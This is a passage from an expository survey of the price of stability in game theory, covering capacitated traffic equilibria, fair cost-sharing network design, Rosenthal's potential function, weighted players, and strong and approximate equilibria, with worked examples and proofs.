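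The next step is to replace the frozen delays with the real ones. On a road where the equilibrium traffic is v and the other flow puts x, the frozen delay is c(v) and the real one is c(x). The frozen total for the road exceeds the real total by x · (c(v) − c(x)). This difference is positive only if x is below v and the road is therefore faster than it was at equilibrium. Correa and colleagues measure it as a share of the road's total delay at equilibrium, v · c(v), and define β as the largest possible share:

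β = the maximum of x · (c(v) − c(x)) / (v · c(v)),

taken over all traffic levels x and v and all delay functions c in the class. (If the share only approaches its largest value, β is the limit.)

On each road, the frozen total for x is then at most the real total for x plus β times the equilibrium total. Adding up the roads gives

Σ c_e(f_e) · x_e ≤ C(x) + β · C(f).

Now let x be the social optimum. By the first inequality, C(f) is at most the left side, so

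C(f) ≤ C(optimum) + β · C(f).

Subtracting β · C(f) from both sides and dividing by 1 − β gives

C(f) ≤ C(optimum) / (1 − β).

The Beckmann equilibrium is one of the capacitated equilibria, so the best of them also satisfies this bound, and the price of stability is at most 1/(1 − β). The bound depends only on the delay functions, not on the number of roads, the shape of the network, the capacities or the number of different trips.

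### The values of the bound

For linear delays, cutting a road's traffic to a fraction t of its equilibrium level leaves at least a fraction t of the delay. The share in the definition of β is then at most t · (1 − t), which has a maximum of 1/4 at t = 1/2. The bound is therefore 1/(1 − 1/4) = 4/3.

If the delays are polynomials of degree n with no negative coefficients, at least a fraction tⁿ of the delay remains. The share is then at most t · (1 − tⁿ), whose maximum is n / (n + 1)^(1 + 1/n).

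| Degree of the delay functions | β | Bound on the price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 4/3 |
| 2 | 0.385 | 1.626 |
| 3 | 0.472 | 1.896 |
| 4 | 0.535 | 2.151 |

Roughgarden had already proved these bounds for networks without capacities, where they apply to every equilibrium. His proof needed the same conditions on delay functions as the 2003 paper. The proof with β works without these conditions and also gives a bound of 4/3 for concave delays, which rise more and more slowly as traffic grows.

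The theorem still holds if a road's delay jumps upwards at some level of traffic, provided that the lower value applies at exactly that level. An example with two units of traffic and two roads shows why this condition is needed. The first road takes x hours when it carries x units. The second takes x hours below 1 unit and x + 1 hours above 1 unit. If its delay at exactly 1 unit is 1 hour, putting one unit on each road is an equilibrium. If its delay at exactly 1 unit is 2 hours, drivers want to leave the second road, but as soon as a few do, it becomes the faster one and drivers want to return. The flow with one unit on each road still minimises Φ, but no equilibrium exists.

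### Why the bound is tight

The bound applies to the Beckmann equilibrium, which isn't always the best equilibrium. Schulz and Stier Moses illustrate this with an example in which two groups, each with two units of traffic, can both use a central road. The central road takes 1 hour and has a capacity of 1. Each group also has its own road. The first group's road takes x + 1 hours when x units use it, and the second group's takes x hours.

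The central road is always faster than or as fast as the alternatives, so any way of dividing its single unit of space between the groups is an equilibrium. At the Beckmann equilibrium, the first group gets all of it. One unit then travels by the central road in 1 hour, and the first group's other unit and both of the second group's units each take 2 hours, for a total of 7. If the first group gets only 3/4 of the space and the second gets 1/4, the total delay falls to

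1 + 5/4 · 9/4 + 7/4 · 7/4 = 6.875.

This is both the social optimum and an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. Total travel time is about 1.8% higher in the Beckmann equilibrium.

The Beckmann equilibrium divides the central road's capacity between the two groups as a single toll would. A toll equivalent to one hour of travel would raise the central road's total to 2 hours, the same as each group's own road, so neither group would have a reason to switch. At the optimum, the first group's own road takes 2.25 hours and the second's takes 1.75, so no single toll could leave both groups indifferent. The first group's drivers gain more from using the central road, but moving some of the second group there relieves more congestion overall.

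The upper bound is for an equilibrium that isn't the best, but it is also tight for the best one, because the worst examples have no capacities. In these examples, v units of traffic travel between the ends of two parallel roads, as in Pigou's example. One road has a delay of c(x) when it carries x units, and the other has a constant delay of c(v). At equilibrium, everyone can take the first road, for a total delay of v · c(v). If x units stay on it and the rest move to the other road, the total falls by x · (c(v) − c(x)), the quantity in the definition of β. With the delay function and traffic level that make this saving as large as possible as a fraction of v · c(v), the optimum is (1 − β) · v · c(v), and the ratio is exactly 1/(1 − β).

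Without capacities, all equilibria have the same total travel time. The price of stability with capacities is therefore exactly 1/(1 − β) for any class of delay functions that includes the constants, the same as the price of anarchy without capacities. Capacities can make the worst equilibrium arbitrarily bad compared with the optimum, but they don't increase the worst-case ratio of the best equilibrium's total travel time to the optimum.

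### Comparison with doubled traffic

The factor 1/(1 − β) becomes large when delays rise steeply. Correa and colleagues also prove that, however steeply delays rise, the total delay at the Beckmann equilibrium is at most that of the best flow for twice the traffic on the same network with all capacities doubled. Roughgarden and Tardos had proved this for networks without capacities.

The proof uses the same two steps. Let x be any permitted flow in the doubled problem. Half of x meets the original demand and respects the original capacities, so its total delay is at least C(f) when road delays are fixed at their equilibrium values. With the same fixed delays, the total delay of x is therefore at least 2 · C(f).

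On each road, the frozen cost of x is at most its real cost plus the road's equilibrium cost. If x puts more traffic on the road than f does, the real delay is at least the frozen delay, so the frozen cost of x is at most its real cost. Otherwise, the frozen cost of x is at most the equilibrium cost. Summed over all roads, the frozen cost of x is at most C(x) + C(f). Therefore 2 · C(f) ≤ C(x) + C(f), so C(f) ≤ C(x).

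This result means that a planner who controlled all the routes, but had to accommodate twice as many drivers, could not get a lower total delay than selfish drivers produce now. It does not imply that the equilibrium is close to the optimum for the existing traffic.

### Planning with user equilibria

Traffic engineers use equilibria to predict where drivers will go and, in proposals for route-guidance systems, to decide where to send them. Many experts would prefer the social optimum in principle, but it is hard to implement because some drivers would have to take slow routes for the benefit of others. Correa and colleagues conclude that their bounds justify using equilibria, since planners lose only a limited amount by doing so.

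In the worst case, the bounds allow a loss of 33% for linear delays and 115% for polynomial delays of degree 4. Stier-Moses reports that studies of realistic road and telecommunications networks found equilibria about 10% worse than the optimum. Even a loss of that size matters on a national scale. The thesis cites an estimate that congestion cost the United States $67.5 billion in 2000, including 3.6 billion hours of lost time.

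Stier-Moses therefore also considers route guidance that gives up exact stability and minimises total delay while excluding any route that is too long compared with the driver's alternatives. Some drivers could still gain by ignoring their instructions, but only to a limited extent. On several real road networks, this produced notably lower total delays than the equilibrium, with similar fairness between drivers. Part of the loss at an equilibrium thus comes from requiring that no driver can gain anything by switching.

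The case for equilibria also depends on which one occurs. If a route-guidance system proposes the Beckmann equilibrium and drivers start out following it, none can gain by switching alone, and the bound applies. But engineers who only want to predict what drivers will do need a reason to expect this equilibrium and not a worse one. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had preferred to study the worst equilibrium because, without explicit control, nobody can guarantee which one will emerge. Stier-Moses knew of no empirical study showing that real traffic settles near the Beckmann equilibrium.

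Correa and colleagues offer a theoretical argument that it might. Suppose each road has, instead of a hard limit, an extra delay that is negligible at low traffic but grows without bound as traffic nears the road's capacity. The network then has no explicit capacities, so all its equilibria have the same total delay. As the extra delay shrinks, while still becoming infinite at capacity, any flow that these equilibria approach is a Beckmann equilibrium of the network with hard limits.

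The drivers' routes approach those of the Beckmann equilibrium, but their total delay may not approach its total delay. The two roads from the beginning of this section have delays of 1 and 2 hours, with room for one unit on the faster road. With a hard limit, the total delay is 3, which is optimal. With the extra delay, drivers keep joining the faster road until it also takes 2 hours, so the total is 4 however small the extra delay is at low traffic. The optimum still approaches 3, because a planner can keep the faster road slightly below capacity. The ratio of the equilibrium's total delay to the optimum therefore approaches 4/3 instead of 1. A planner who relies on the Beckmann equilibrium's total delay also has to assume that a full road turns drivers away without slowing down the drivers already on it.

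## Anshelevich and co-authors on sharing the cost of a network

The name "price of stability" came from research on networks that their users pay for, not from the work on traffic. In *Network Design with Weighted Players*, Chen and Roughgarden (2007) trace this research to a proposal by Papadimitriou, which two groups took up independently. One group studied the worst equilibrium. The other group, Elliot Anshelevich, Anirban Dasgupta, Éva Tardos and Tom Wexler, presented a paper on the best equilibrium in 2003 and called its ratio to the optimum the "optimistic price of anarchy".

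The four then worked with Jon Kleinberg and Tim Roughgarden on the 2004 paper, which introduced the name "price of stability". Both papers appeared in journals in 2008. *Near-Optimal Network Design with Selfish Agents* (Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2008), the journal version of the earlier paper, uses the new name, mentions the old one in a footnote, and credits Schulz and Stier Moses with studying the same ratio for traffic.

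In the 2003 paper, players could offer any amount towards the cost of any link, and some networks had no pure equilibrium. The 2004 paper fixed the shares in advance, which guarantees a pure equilibrium and makes it possible to bound the cost of the best one.

### The fair cost-sharing game

There are k players and a network of one-way links. Each link e has a fixed price p_e. Each player has a starting point and a destination, and picks a path between them. The players who use a link split its price equally, so if n_e players use link e, each of them pays p_e/n_e. A player's cost is the total of its shares:

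cost_i = Σ p_e / n_e, over the links e on player i's path.

The n_e users of a link together pay exactly p_e, so the social cost is the sum of the prices of all links that at least one player uses. The social optimum is the cheapest network that connects every player.

This is a congestion game in which each user of a resource, such as a cable, pays less as more players use it. On a road, by contrast, an extra driver slows everyone else. The loss at equilibrium comes from players who stop sharing, because a player who leaves a link ignores the increase in the remaining users' shares of its cost.

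Equal splitting is also called Shapley cost sharing, because it follows from the Shapley value, a general rule for dividing a joint cost. Suppose the users of a link arrive in random order and each pays the cost its arrival adds. The first pays the full price p_e and the rest pay nothing. Each of n users has a 1/n chance of being first, so each pays p_e/n on average. Anshelevich and colleagues chose this rule because it is simple and because economists had shown that only it satisfies certain sets of fairness axioms.

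### Four players leave the cheapest network

Suppose four players want to reach the same destination. Each can get to a common junction for free, and from there a shared path to the destination costs 1 + ε, where ε is a small positive number. Each player also has a private path, which costs 1 for player 1, 1/2 for player 2, 1/3 for player 3 and 1/4 for player 4.

At the optimum, all four players use the shared path, at a total cost of 1 + ε. Each pays (1 + ε)/4, slightly more than player 4's private path costs, so player 4 leaves. The other three now pay (1 + ε)/3 each, slightly more than player 3's private path costs, so player 3 leaves too. The table shows the departures for ε = 0.12.

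| Player who leaves | Share of the common path before leaving | Price of the private path | Total cost afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody yet | – | – | 1.12 |
| 4 | 0.28 | 0.25 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.373 | 0.333 | 1.703 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.5 | 2.203 |
| 1 | 1.12 | 1 | 2.083 |

All four players end up on their private paths, at a total cost of 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 = 25/12. Compared with the optimum, player 4 saves 0.03 and the other three pay more.

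No other equilibrium exists. Suppose some players share the common path, and let j be the highest-numbered of them. At most j players are then sharing, so player j pays at least (1 + ε)/j and would pay only 1/j by switching to its private path. The price of stability is therefore 25/12 divided by 1 + ε, which approaches 25/12, or about 2.08, as ε shrinks to zero.

With k players and private paths that cost 1, 1/2, and so on down to 1/k, the same argument gives a ratio that approaches the harmonic number H(k). H(k) grows slowly, from about 2.9 for 10 players to about 5.2 for 100 and about 14.4 for 1,000,000. The price of anarchy under this rule can equal k, as in the two-link example.

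The example needs one-way links. If traffic could run in both directions, the first three players could go through the junction to player 4's starting point and share that player's cheap path.

### Rosenthal's potential function

Anshelevich and colleagues proved that no network with k players has a price of stability above H(k). Tracking the total cost is not enough to prove this, because the total can rise or fall as players move. In the table, it rises three times and then falls, even though each player moved to save money.

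The proof instead uses a potential function, which is one function of the outcome that changes by exactly the amount the moving player's own cost changes. Rosenthal (1973), in *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, found such a function for every congestion game on a network. Let c_e(n) be the cost of link e to each user when n players use it. Rosenthal's potential is

Φ = Σ [c_e(1) + c_e(2) + ... + c_e(n_e)], over all links e.

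This is Beckmann's function from the traffic model with a sum in place of the integral. Rosenthal wanted a version for travellers who can't divide themselves between routes, because rounding the fluid solution can be misleading. In one of his examples, six travellers leave the same town for six different places. Each has a direct road that costs 40 times the square of its traffic, and all six can also use a common road that costs 7 plus its traffic. The fluid solution sends half of each traveller by each route, so the common road carries 3 units and both routes cost 10. But a direct road costs a whole traveller 40, and the common road never costs more than 13, so all six take the common road at the only equilibrium.

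To see why Φ tracks the mover's cost, suppose the users of each link arrive one at a time. Each pays an equal share of the link's cost, counting only the users who have arrived so far, and this payment doesn't change when others join later. Φ is the total of these payments. It depends only on how many players use each link, so we can treat any player as the last to arrive.

Now suppose a player switches from path P to path Q.

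- On a link in P but not in Q, the number of users falls from n_e to n_e − 1. The sum for that link loses its last term, c_e(n_e), which is what the player was paying.
- On a link in Q but not in P, the number of users rises from n_e to n_e + 1. The sum gains the term c_e(n_e + 1), which is what the player will now pay.
- On a link in both paths, nothing changes.

Adding these up gives

Φ(after) − Φ(before) = cost_i(after) − cost_i(before).

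When a player switches paths, the change in Φ doesn't include the effect on the other players' costs. When player 4 leaves the shared path in the example, the other three together pay 0.28 more and player 4 pays 0.03 less. Total cost rises by 0.25, while Φ falls by 0.03.

Rosenthal assumed that costs never fall as use increases, which is natural for roads, but noted that the proof doesn't rely on it. The argument therefore also covers fair cost sharing, where c_e(n) = p_e/n. The sum for each link is then p_e · (1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n_e), so

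Φ = Σ p_e · H(n_e).

In the four-player example, Φ starts at 1.12 × 25/12, or about 2.333. As the players leave one by one, it falls to 2.303, 2.263, 2.203 and 2.083, each time by the amount the departing player saves.

A game with finitely many players and paths has finitely many outcomes. Each time a player saves money by switching paths, Φ falls, so a series of such switches never returns to an earlier outcome. The players must therefore eventually reach an outcome where nobody can save by switching, which means that every fair cost-sharing game has a pure equilibrium.

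### Proving the H(k) bound

Rosenthal used the potential Φ to show that equilibria exist, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley later extended the method to a wider class of games. Anshelevich and colleagues related Φ to the social cost C in order to compare the cost of an equilibrium with the optimum, which the earlier work had not done.

Each link in use adds p_e to the social cost and p_e · H(n_e) to the potential. It has at least 1 user and at most k, so H(n_e) lies between 1 and H(k). Adding up the links gives, for every outcome s,

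C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ H(k) · C(s).

Let s* be the social optimum. Start there and let players make improving moves, one at a time, until they reach an equilibrium s. Then:

1. Φ(s*) ≤ H(k) · C(s*), by the right half of the inequality.
2. Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*), because no improving move raises Φ.
3. C(s) ≤ Φ(s), by the left half of the inequality.

Together these give

C(s) ≤ Φ(s) ≤ Φ(s*) ≤ H(k) · C(s*).

The equilibrium s costs at most H(k) times the optimum, and the best equilibrium costs no more than s, so the price of stability is at most H(k).

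*Restoring Pure Equilibria to Weighted Congestion Games*, by Kollias and Roughgarden, summarises a shorter version of the proof that doesn't need the sequence of moves. It uses the outcome with the lowest potential. This outcome is an equilibrium, because any improving move would lower Φ further. Its potential is at most Φ(s*), so the same chain of inequalities applies.

In the example with private paths, all three steps are nearly equalities. At the optimum, every player uses the only link in use that costs anything, so Φ(s*) is exactly H(k) times the cost. The players save very little as they move to the equilibrium, so Φ hardly falls. At the equilibrium, no players share a link that costs anything, so cost and potential are equal. A network can come close to the worst case only if each step is close to equality. If no link in the optimal network has more than m users, the first step gives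 H(m) in place of H(k). A network with a million players therefore has a price of stability of at most 2.93 if at most ten of them share any link at the optimum.

### Which equilibria the bound covers

The proof shows that at least one equilibrium is within the bound. It also shows that if players start at the optimum, any sequence of improving moves ends at such an equilibrium.

If the players start from some other outcome s₀, the same inequalities show only that they end up at a cost of at most H(k) · C(s₀). If s₀ costs twice the optimum, the guarantee weakens to 2 · H(k) times the optimum, and if s₀ is a very expensive network, the guarantee may be useless.

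In the two-link example, the players may all start on the expensive link. Nobody then moves, although the potential is k · H(k), k times its value when everyone uses the cheap link. Several players would have to switch together to reduce the potential.

So the bound is most useful to someone who can choose where the players start. That person also needs to know a cheap network to start from, and finding the best equilibrium is computationally hard. Best-response dynamics can also take exponentially many steps to reach an equilibrium.

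### The general form of the argument

The proof uses only two facts about fair cost sharing, namely that the potential is never below the social cost and never more than H(k) times it. Anshelevich and colleagues therefore state it for any game with a potential function. Suppose that for every outcome s,

C(s) ≤ A · Φ(s) and Φ(s) ≤ B · C(s).

Then the price of stability is at most A · B. If s is an equilibrium that players reach by improving moves from the optimum s*, then

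C(s) ≤ A · Φ(s) ≤ A · Φ(s*) ≤ A · B · C(s*).

For fair cost sharing, A = 1 and B = H(k). Multiplying the potential by a constant changes A and B but not their product, so the bound depends on how much the ratio of potential to cost varies between outcomes. If potential and cost were always proportional, the price of stability would be 1, because players who lowered the potential would also lower the social cost.

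The general form can handle links that are cheaper to share but slower when busy. Suppose a user of link e pays p_e/n_e and also has a delay proportional to n_e, say a · n_e. The delay part of the social cost is n_e · a · n_e = a · n_e². The corresponding part of the potential is

a · (1 + 2 + ... + n_e) = a · n_e · (n_e + 1)/2,

which is at least half of the social cost and never more than all of it. For the price part, the potential is between 1 and H(k) times the cost, as before. So A = 2 and B = H(k) work for the whole game, and the price of stability is at most 2 · H(k). If the delays are polynomials of degree at most l with no negative coefficients, the bound is (l + 1) · H(k).

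### Other costs, resources and capacities

A link's price can also depend on how many users it serves. Capacity often comes with a bulk discount, so a cable for two users costs more than a cable for one, but less than twice as much. Let p_e(n) be the total price of link e for n users. Suppose that p_e never falls as n grows and that it is concave, meaning that each additional user adds no more to the price than the one before. The users still split the price equally, and the bound is still H(k).

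The proof needs the same two inequalities. The potential of a link with n users is now

p_e(1)/1 + p_e(2)/2 + ... + p_e(n)/n.

No total price in this sum is above p_e(n), so the sum is at most H(n) · p_e(n). Because of the bulk discount, the price per user never rises with the number of users, so each of the n terms is at least p_e(n)/n and the sum is at least p_e(n). For example, if a cable costs 6 for one user, 8 for two and 9 for three, its potential with three users is 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which is between its price of 9 and the upper limit of 11/6 × 9 = 16.5.

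The same result covers players who dislike long paths. If every link has an added cost of 1 per user, each player pays 1 for every link on its path, on top of its shares of the original link costs. The result still applies because the total cost of each link remains concave in the number of users.

The proof doesn't depend on the network, so it also holds when players choose sets of other resources, such as machines or databases, as long as the users of each resource split its price equally. In the original game, a player may need to connect more than two points, and then chooses a set of links that joins them all instead of a single path.

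The bound also holds when players have private preferences over these sets. If player i also bears a cost d_i that depends only on its own choice, we add d_i to the potential. A move still changes the potential and the mover's cost by the same amount. The social cost includes the same added term, so the potential remains between 1 and H(k) times the social cost. This is no longer strictly a congestion game, since two players who choose the same set may bear different costs.

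The bound also holds when links have capacities. Suppose at most u_e players may use link e, and players can move only to paths with room. The optimum respects the capacities, so players can start there and make only permitted moves. Each move lowers Φ, so the process ends at a stable outcome that costs at most H(k) times the optimum. Capacities can even improve the bound. If no link has room for more than m players, the bound is H(m), because the optimum can't put more than m players on any link.

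### Players of unequal weight

In all these extensions, a player's share depends only on how many others use the link. In practice, some users send much more traffic than others. Chen and Roughgarden mention internet providers with different numbers of customers, and groups of players who collude to act as one large player. The natural rule is to charge in proportion to use. Player i has a weight w_i of at least 1 and pays the fraction w_i/W_e of link e's price, where W_e is the total weight of the players on the link.

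Under this rule Rosenthal's argument fails, because the order of arrival matters. For example, suppose two players with weights 1 and 2 share a link with a price of 1. If the light player arrives first, it pays 1 and the heavy player then pays 2/3, for a total of 5/3. If the heavy player arrives first, it pays 1 and the light player then pays 1/3, for a total of 4/3. A potential function would have to rise by both 5/3 and 4/3 between the same two outcomes, so none exists.

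With two players, multiplying each payment by the player's weight fixes this. The total is then the same in either order, 1 · 1 + 2 · 2/3 = 7/3 in one and 2 · 1 + 1 · 1/3 = 7/3 in the other. The resulting function changes by the mover's saving times the mover's weight, so it still falls with every improving move, and a pure equilibrium exists. Anshelevich and colleagues proved this for every weighted game in which at most two players can use any given link.

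The remedy fails with three players. If their weights are 1, 1 and 2, the weighted payments add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1 = 2.5 when the player with weight 2 arrives last, but to 2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or about 2.58, when that player arrives first.

In their 2004 conference paper, Anshelevich and colleagues wrote that they believed weighted games always have a pure equilibrium, but they left the question open. Chen and Roughgarden found a counterexample with three players. In one version, the players have weights 4, 2 and 1 and share a destination, which they can reach by a final link priced at 1. Two links, left and right, lead to the final link, each priced at about 8/7. The light player can use either. The heavy player can use the left link or its own direct link, priced at about 12/7, and the medium player can use the right link or its own direct link, priced at about 10/7. Tiny adjustments to these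 prices break the ties.

Suppose the light player goes left. The medium player would have to pay for the whole right link, so it takes its direct link. The heavy player would pay 4/5 of the left link and 4/5 of the final link, which is slightly more than its direct link costs, so it also goes direct. The light player is now alone and moves to the right side, which is slightly cheaper for it. The medium player then joins it, because sharing brings its cost just below that of its direct link. With both of them on the final link, the heavy player's share of that link falls to 4/7, which makes the left route slightly cheaper than its direct link. Once the heavy player is on the left, the light player would pay only 1/5 of the left link, compared with 1/3 of the right one, so it moves back to the left and the cycle repeats.

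The same construction works for weights w², w and 1 with any w above 1, so even small differences in weight can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. But Anshelevich and colleagues proved that when all players have the same starting point and destination, a pure equilibrium always exists and the price of stability is 1.

The H(k) bound fails even in weighted games that have an equilibrium. Anshelevich and colleagues change the example with private paths so that the shared path costs 1, each private path costs 1/2, and the players' weights double from one to the next (1, 2, 4 and so on). Each player outweighs all the lighter ones combined, so the heaviest player on the shared path always pays more than half its cost and switches to a private path. With four players, the heaviest pays 8/15, the next then pays 4/7, the next 2/3, and the last would pay the full cost. All k players end up on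 private paths at a total cost of k/2, while the optimum costs 1.

The price of stability is therefore k/2, which exceeds H(k) when there are at least five players. With 20 players it is 10, whereas it is at most about 3.6 when players have equal weights. Chen and Roughgarden later constructed weighted games in which the ratio grows in proportion to the players' total weight.

### What other sharing rules and approximate equilibria recover

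A potential for weighted players may be far from the social cost, so it doesn't by itself give a good bound. With two players of weights 1 and 100, the weighted potential of a link equals its price if only the light player uses it, and is about 100 times its price if both do. The general theorem then gives a bound of about 100, although the true ratio is below 2.

Kollias and Roughgarden showed that a different way of dividing each link's price restores a weighted potential for any number of players. Under their rule, players with weights 1, 1 and 2 pay 7/30, 7/30 and 8/15 of a link's price, instead of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. They needed a new proof to bound the price of stability, because the gap between the potential and the cost can be much larger than the gap between the equilibrium and the optimum. The worst-case price of stability is exactly the sum of the shares that players pay on arrival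 when they join a link with a price of 1 in order from lightest to heaviest. This sum is again H(k) for k players with equal weights. It still grows logarithmically with k if the weights differ by at most a constant factor, and it is at most of order √k for weights 1, 2, ..., k.

With two players, their rule is the same as proportional sharing, and for weights 1 and w their formula gives 1 + w/(1 + w). Anshelevich and colleagues state a limit of 1 + 1/(1 + w) when w is at least 1, but this is too low whenever w is above 1. In one counterexample, w is 2, the shared path costs slightly more than 1, and the private paths cost 2/3 for the heavy player and 1 for the light one. The heavy player leaves the shared path first, and then the light player leaves too, for a total cost of 5/3, while the stated limit is 4/3.

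Chen and Roughgarden kept proportional shares and relaxed the definition of equilibrium instead. In an approximate equilibrium, no player can reduce its cost by more than a given factor by switching strategies. They proved that every weighted game has an approximate equilibrium with a factor of order log w_max, where w_max is the largest weight and the smallest is 1. If the factor is allowed to grow to the order of the logarithm of the total weight, some approximate equilibrium costs at most a constant times the optimum.

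This result was new even for players of equal weight, for whom a tolerance of order log k is enough. In the four-player example with ε = 0.12, a much smaller tolerance is enough. No player can cut its cost by more than a factor of 1.12 by leaving the optimum, so the optimum itself is stable if players ignore savings of that size.

In other networks, players must tolerate a larger factor. Chen and Roughgarden divide the price of every private path in the k-player example by f. The next player to leave the shared path can then cut its cost by slightly more than a factor of f, so even players who tolerate a factor of f leave one after another. They end up paying H(k)/f in total, while the shared path still costs 1 + ε. To guarantee a network within a constant factor of the optimum, players must therefore tolerate a factor that grows in proportion to log k.

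## The price of stability as the cost of a stable protocol

A bound on the best equilibrium matters only to someone who can influence which equilibrium occurs. Anshelevich and colleagues had the designer of a protocol in mind. They observed that in most networks nobody dictates what the users do, but a protocol in effect proposes an outcome to all of them, and each user can accept it or defect.

### The designer's problem

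Their argument has four steps:

1. The designer proposes one outcome, and every player learns its part in it.
2. Each player either accepts its part or defects to another strategy. It decides alone and takes for granted that the others will accept.
3. The designer can't force anyone to accept, so the proposal holds only if no player gains by defecting alone. This is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.
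4. A designer who wants a low social cost therefore proposes the best Nash equilibrium.

Anshelevich and colleagues describe the best equilibrium as "the optimal solution that can be proposed from which no user will defect". A designer who could compel players would impose the social optimum instead, so the difference between the two is the loss due to stability.

In the network where four players can share a path that costs 1.12, a designer who can only make proposals has to propose the private paths, which cost 2.083 in total, or 1.86 times as much. Player 4 would leave the shared path to save only 0.03, so the designer has to accept a network that costs 0.96 more.

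Chen and Roughgarden similarly imagine a central authority that designs a network but is "unable or unwilling" to stop its users from acting selfishly afterwards. The price of stability then measures "the necessary degradation in solution quality" caused by requiring stability.

If nobody proposes an outcome, the price of anarchy is the more suitable ratio. In the two-link example, a designer can achieve the social optimum by proposing the cheap link, but players without a proposal might all settle on the expensive one.

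The argument takes the payment rule as given, and it assumes that the designer can find the best equilibrium and get the players to start there. Its assumptions about the players are also questionable, including that they defect one at a time.

### Defection by groups

Users who can talk to each other may abandon the protocol's proposed outcome together. A strong equilibrium, which Robert Aumann defined in 1959, is an outcome from which no group of players of any size can move so that every member benefits. A single player counts as a group, so every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. In *Strong Equilibrium in Cost Sharing Connection Games*, Epstein, Feldman and Mansour (2007) studied when the fair cost-sharing game has a strong equilibrium and how much it can cost.

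If all players have the same starting point and destination, everyone taking the cheapest path is both the optimum and a strong equilibrium. A group that leaves part of this path has to buy links that cost at least as much as the ones it abandons, and it splits that cost among no more players than before, so nobody in the group gains.

Other networks may have no strong equilibrium. In one of Epstein and colleagues' examples, two players each need a different link that costs 3. To complete the trip, each player can either pay 2 for a private link or pay 1 for a side link to the other player's cost-3 link and split the cost of that link. The table shows what each player pays, with player 1's cost first.

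| | Player 2 joins the other's link | Player 2 uses its private link |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 joins the other's link** | 4, 4 | 5.5, 3.5 |
| **Player 1 uses its private link** | 3.5, 5.5 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. The private link costs a player less whatever the other player does, so the only Nash equilibrium costs each player 5. The price of stability is 10/8, or 1.25. The equilibrium isn't strong, because both players would gain by switching together, so a designer who has to prevent group defections has no stable outcome to propose.

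The group's new arrangement wouldn't last, since either player could then save another 0.5 by returning to its private link. But a strong equilibrium has to withstand even group moves that wouldn't last. Epstein and colleagues note that most games have no strong equilibrium.

For fair cost sharing, they found network shapes that guarantee a strong equilibrium whatever the links cost. If all players start from the same point, every series-parallel network has this guarantee. Such a network is built from single links by joining smaller networks end to end or side by side. If the starting points differ, the guarantee covers only networks in which every end-to-end join adds a single link. The two-player example is series-parallel but doesn't meet this narrower condition.

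When a strong equilibrium exists in a game with n players, it costs at most H(n) times the optimum. To prove this, suppose all n players could move to the optimal network together. At a strong equilibrium, at least one of them, labeled player n, wouldn't gain from the move, so it already pays no more than its share of the optimal network.

Now suppose the other n − 1 players consider the same move without player n. Again, one of them, which we label player n − 1, wouldn't gain. It therefore pays no more than it would if players 1 to n − 1 were the only users of the optimal network, since player n's use of a link can only lower the others' shares of its cost. Repeating this argument shows that each player pays at most what it would pay on arrival if the players joined the optimal network in the order 1, 2, ..., n. These payments add up to Rosenthal's potential at the optimum, which is at most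 H(n) times the optimal cost. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) applies the same analysis to a broader class of games with potential functions.

The bound can't be lower, because in the network with private paths costing 1, 1/2, ..., 1/n, the only Nash equilibrium is also strong. So the worst strong equilibrium has the same guarantee as the best Nash equilibrium. The bad outcome in the two-link example is not a strong equilibrium, since all the players on the expensive link would gain by moving together. *On the value of coordination in network design* (Albers, 2008) reached a similar conclusion for most of the settings it studied, including players of unequal weight. If users can coordinate and a strong equilibrium exists, they may get the usual guarantee without a designer.

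However, group defection can rule out a good proposal. Suppose four players can share a path that costs 1.12. Player 1 also has a private path that costs 1, player 2 has one that costs 1/2, and players 3 and 4 have one between them that costs 1/2. If everyone uses the shared path, each pays 0.28 and nobody gains by leaving alone, so the price of stability is 1. But players 3 and 4 can leave together and pay 0.25 each. Player 2 would then have to pay 0.56, so player 2 leaves too, and player 1 follows. The result is the only strong equilibrium, and it costs 2, about 1.79 times the optimum. Epstein and colleagues give this construction for n players and show that the ratio grows in proportion to log n, while the price of stability remains 1.

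If at most c players can defect together, an outcome that is stable against all such groups costs at most (n/c) · H(c) times the optimum. With 100 players, the bound is 100 if players can defect only alone, about 29 if they can form groups of up to ten, and about 5.2 if all of them can defect together.

### Players who ignore small gains

A user may not bother to switch for a saving of 0.03. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis (2008), in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, worked out how the loss falls as players become more tolerant in congestion games with linear delays. Suppose a player stays as long as its current cost is at most 1 + t times what it would pay after switching. The price of stability, using the best of these approximate equilibria, is then at most

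(1 + √3) / (t + √3), for t between 0 and 1.

| Savings that players ignore | Bound on the price of stability | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.577 | 2.5 |
| Up to a factor of 1.1 | 1.491 | 2.895 |
| Up to a factor of 1.25 | 1.378 | 3.571 |
| Up to a factor of 1.5 | 1.224 | 4.714 |
| Up to a factor of 2 | 1 | 7.333 |

The bound on the price of stability is exact in the first and last rows and nearly exact in the rows between. Tolerant users make a designer's task easier, but they also make a group without a designer more likely to stay in a bad outcome.

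The optimum becomes stable at a factor of 2 because of the way linear delays add up. If a road's delay equals its number of users, n users have a total delay of n². One who leaves lowers this by 2n − 1, which is at least that user's own delay of n. One who joins a road with m users raises its total by 2m + 1, which is less than twice the new user's delay of m + 1. At the optimum, no switch lowers the total. So

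current delay ≤ fall on the old road ≤ rise on the new road ≤ 2 · delay after switching.

For smaller tolerances, Christodoulou and colleagues modify Rosenthal's potential. Let C(s) be the social cost of outcome s, and let L(s) be what the players would pay in total if each were alone on every resource it uses. Their function is

½ · C(s) + ½ · r · L(s), where r = (1 − t)/(1 + t).

With t = 0 this is Rosenthal's potential, and with t = 1 it is half the social cost. An outcome s that minimises it is stable for players with tolerance t. If s* is the optimum, then

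C(s) ≤ C(s) + r · L(s) ≤ C(s*) + r · L(s*) ≤ (1 + r) · C(s*),

because L is never more than C. This gives a bound of 1 + r = 2/(1 + t). To reach the lower figures in the table, Christodoulou and colleagues combine this inequality with the condition that no single switch lowers the function.

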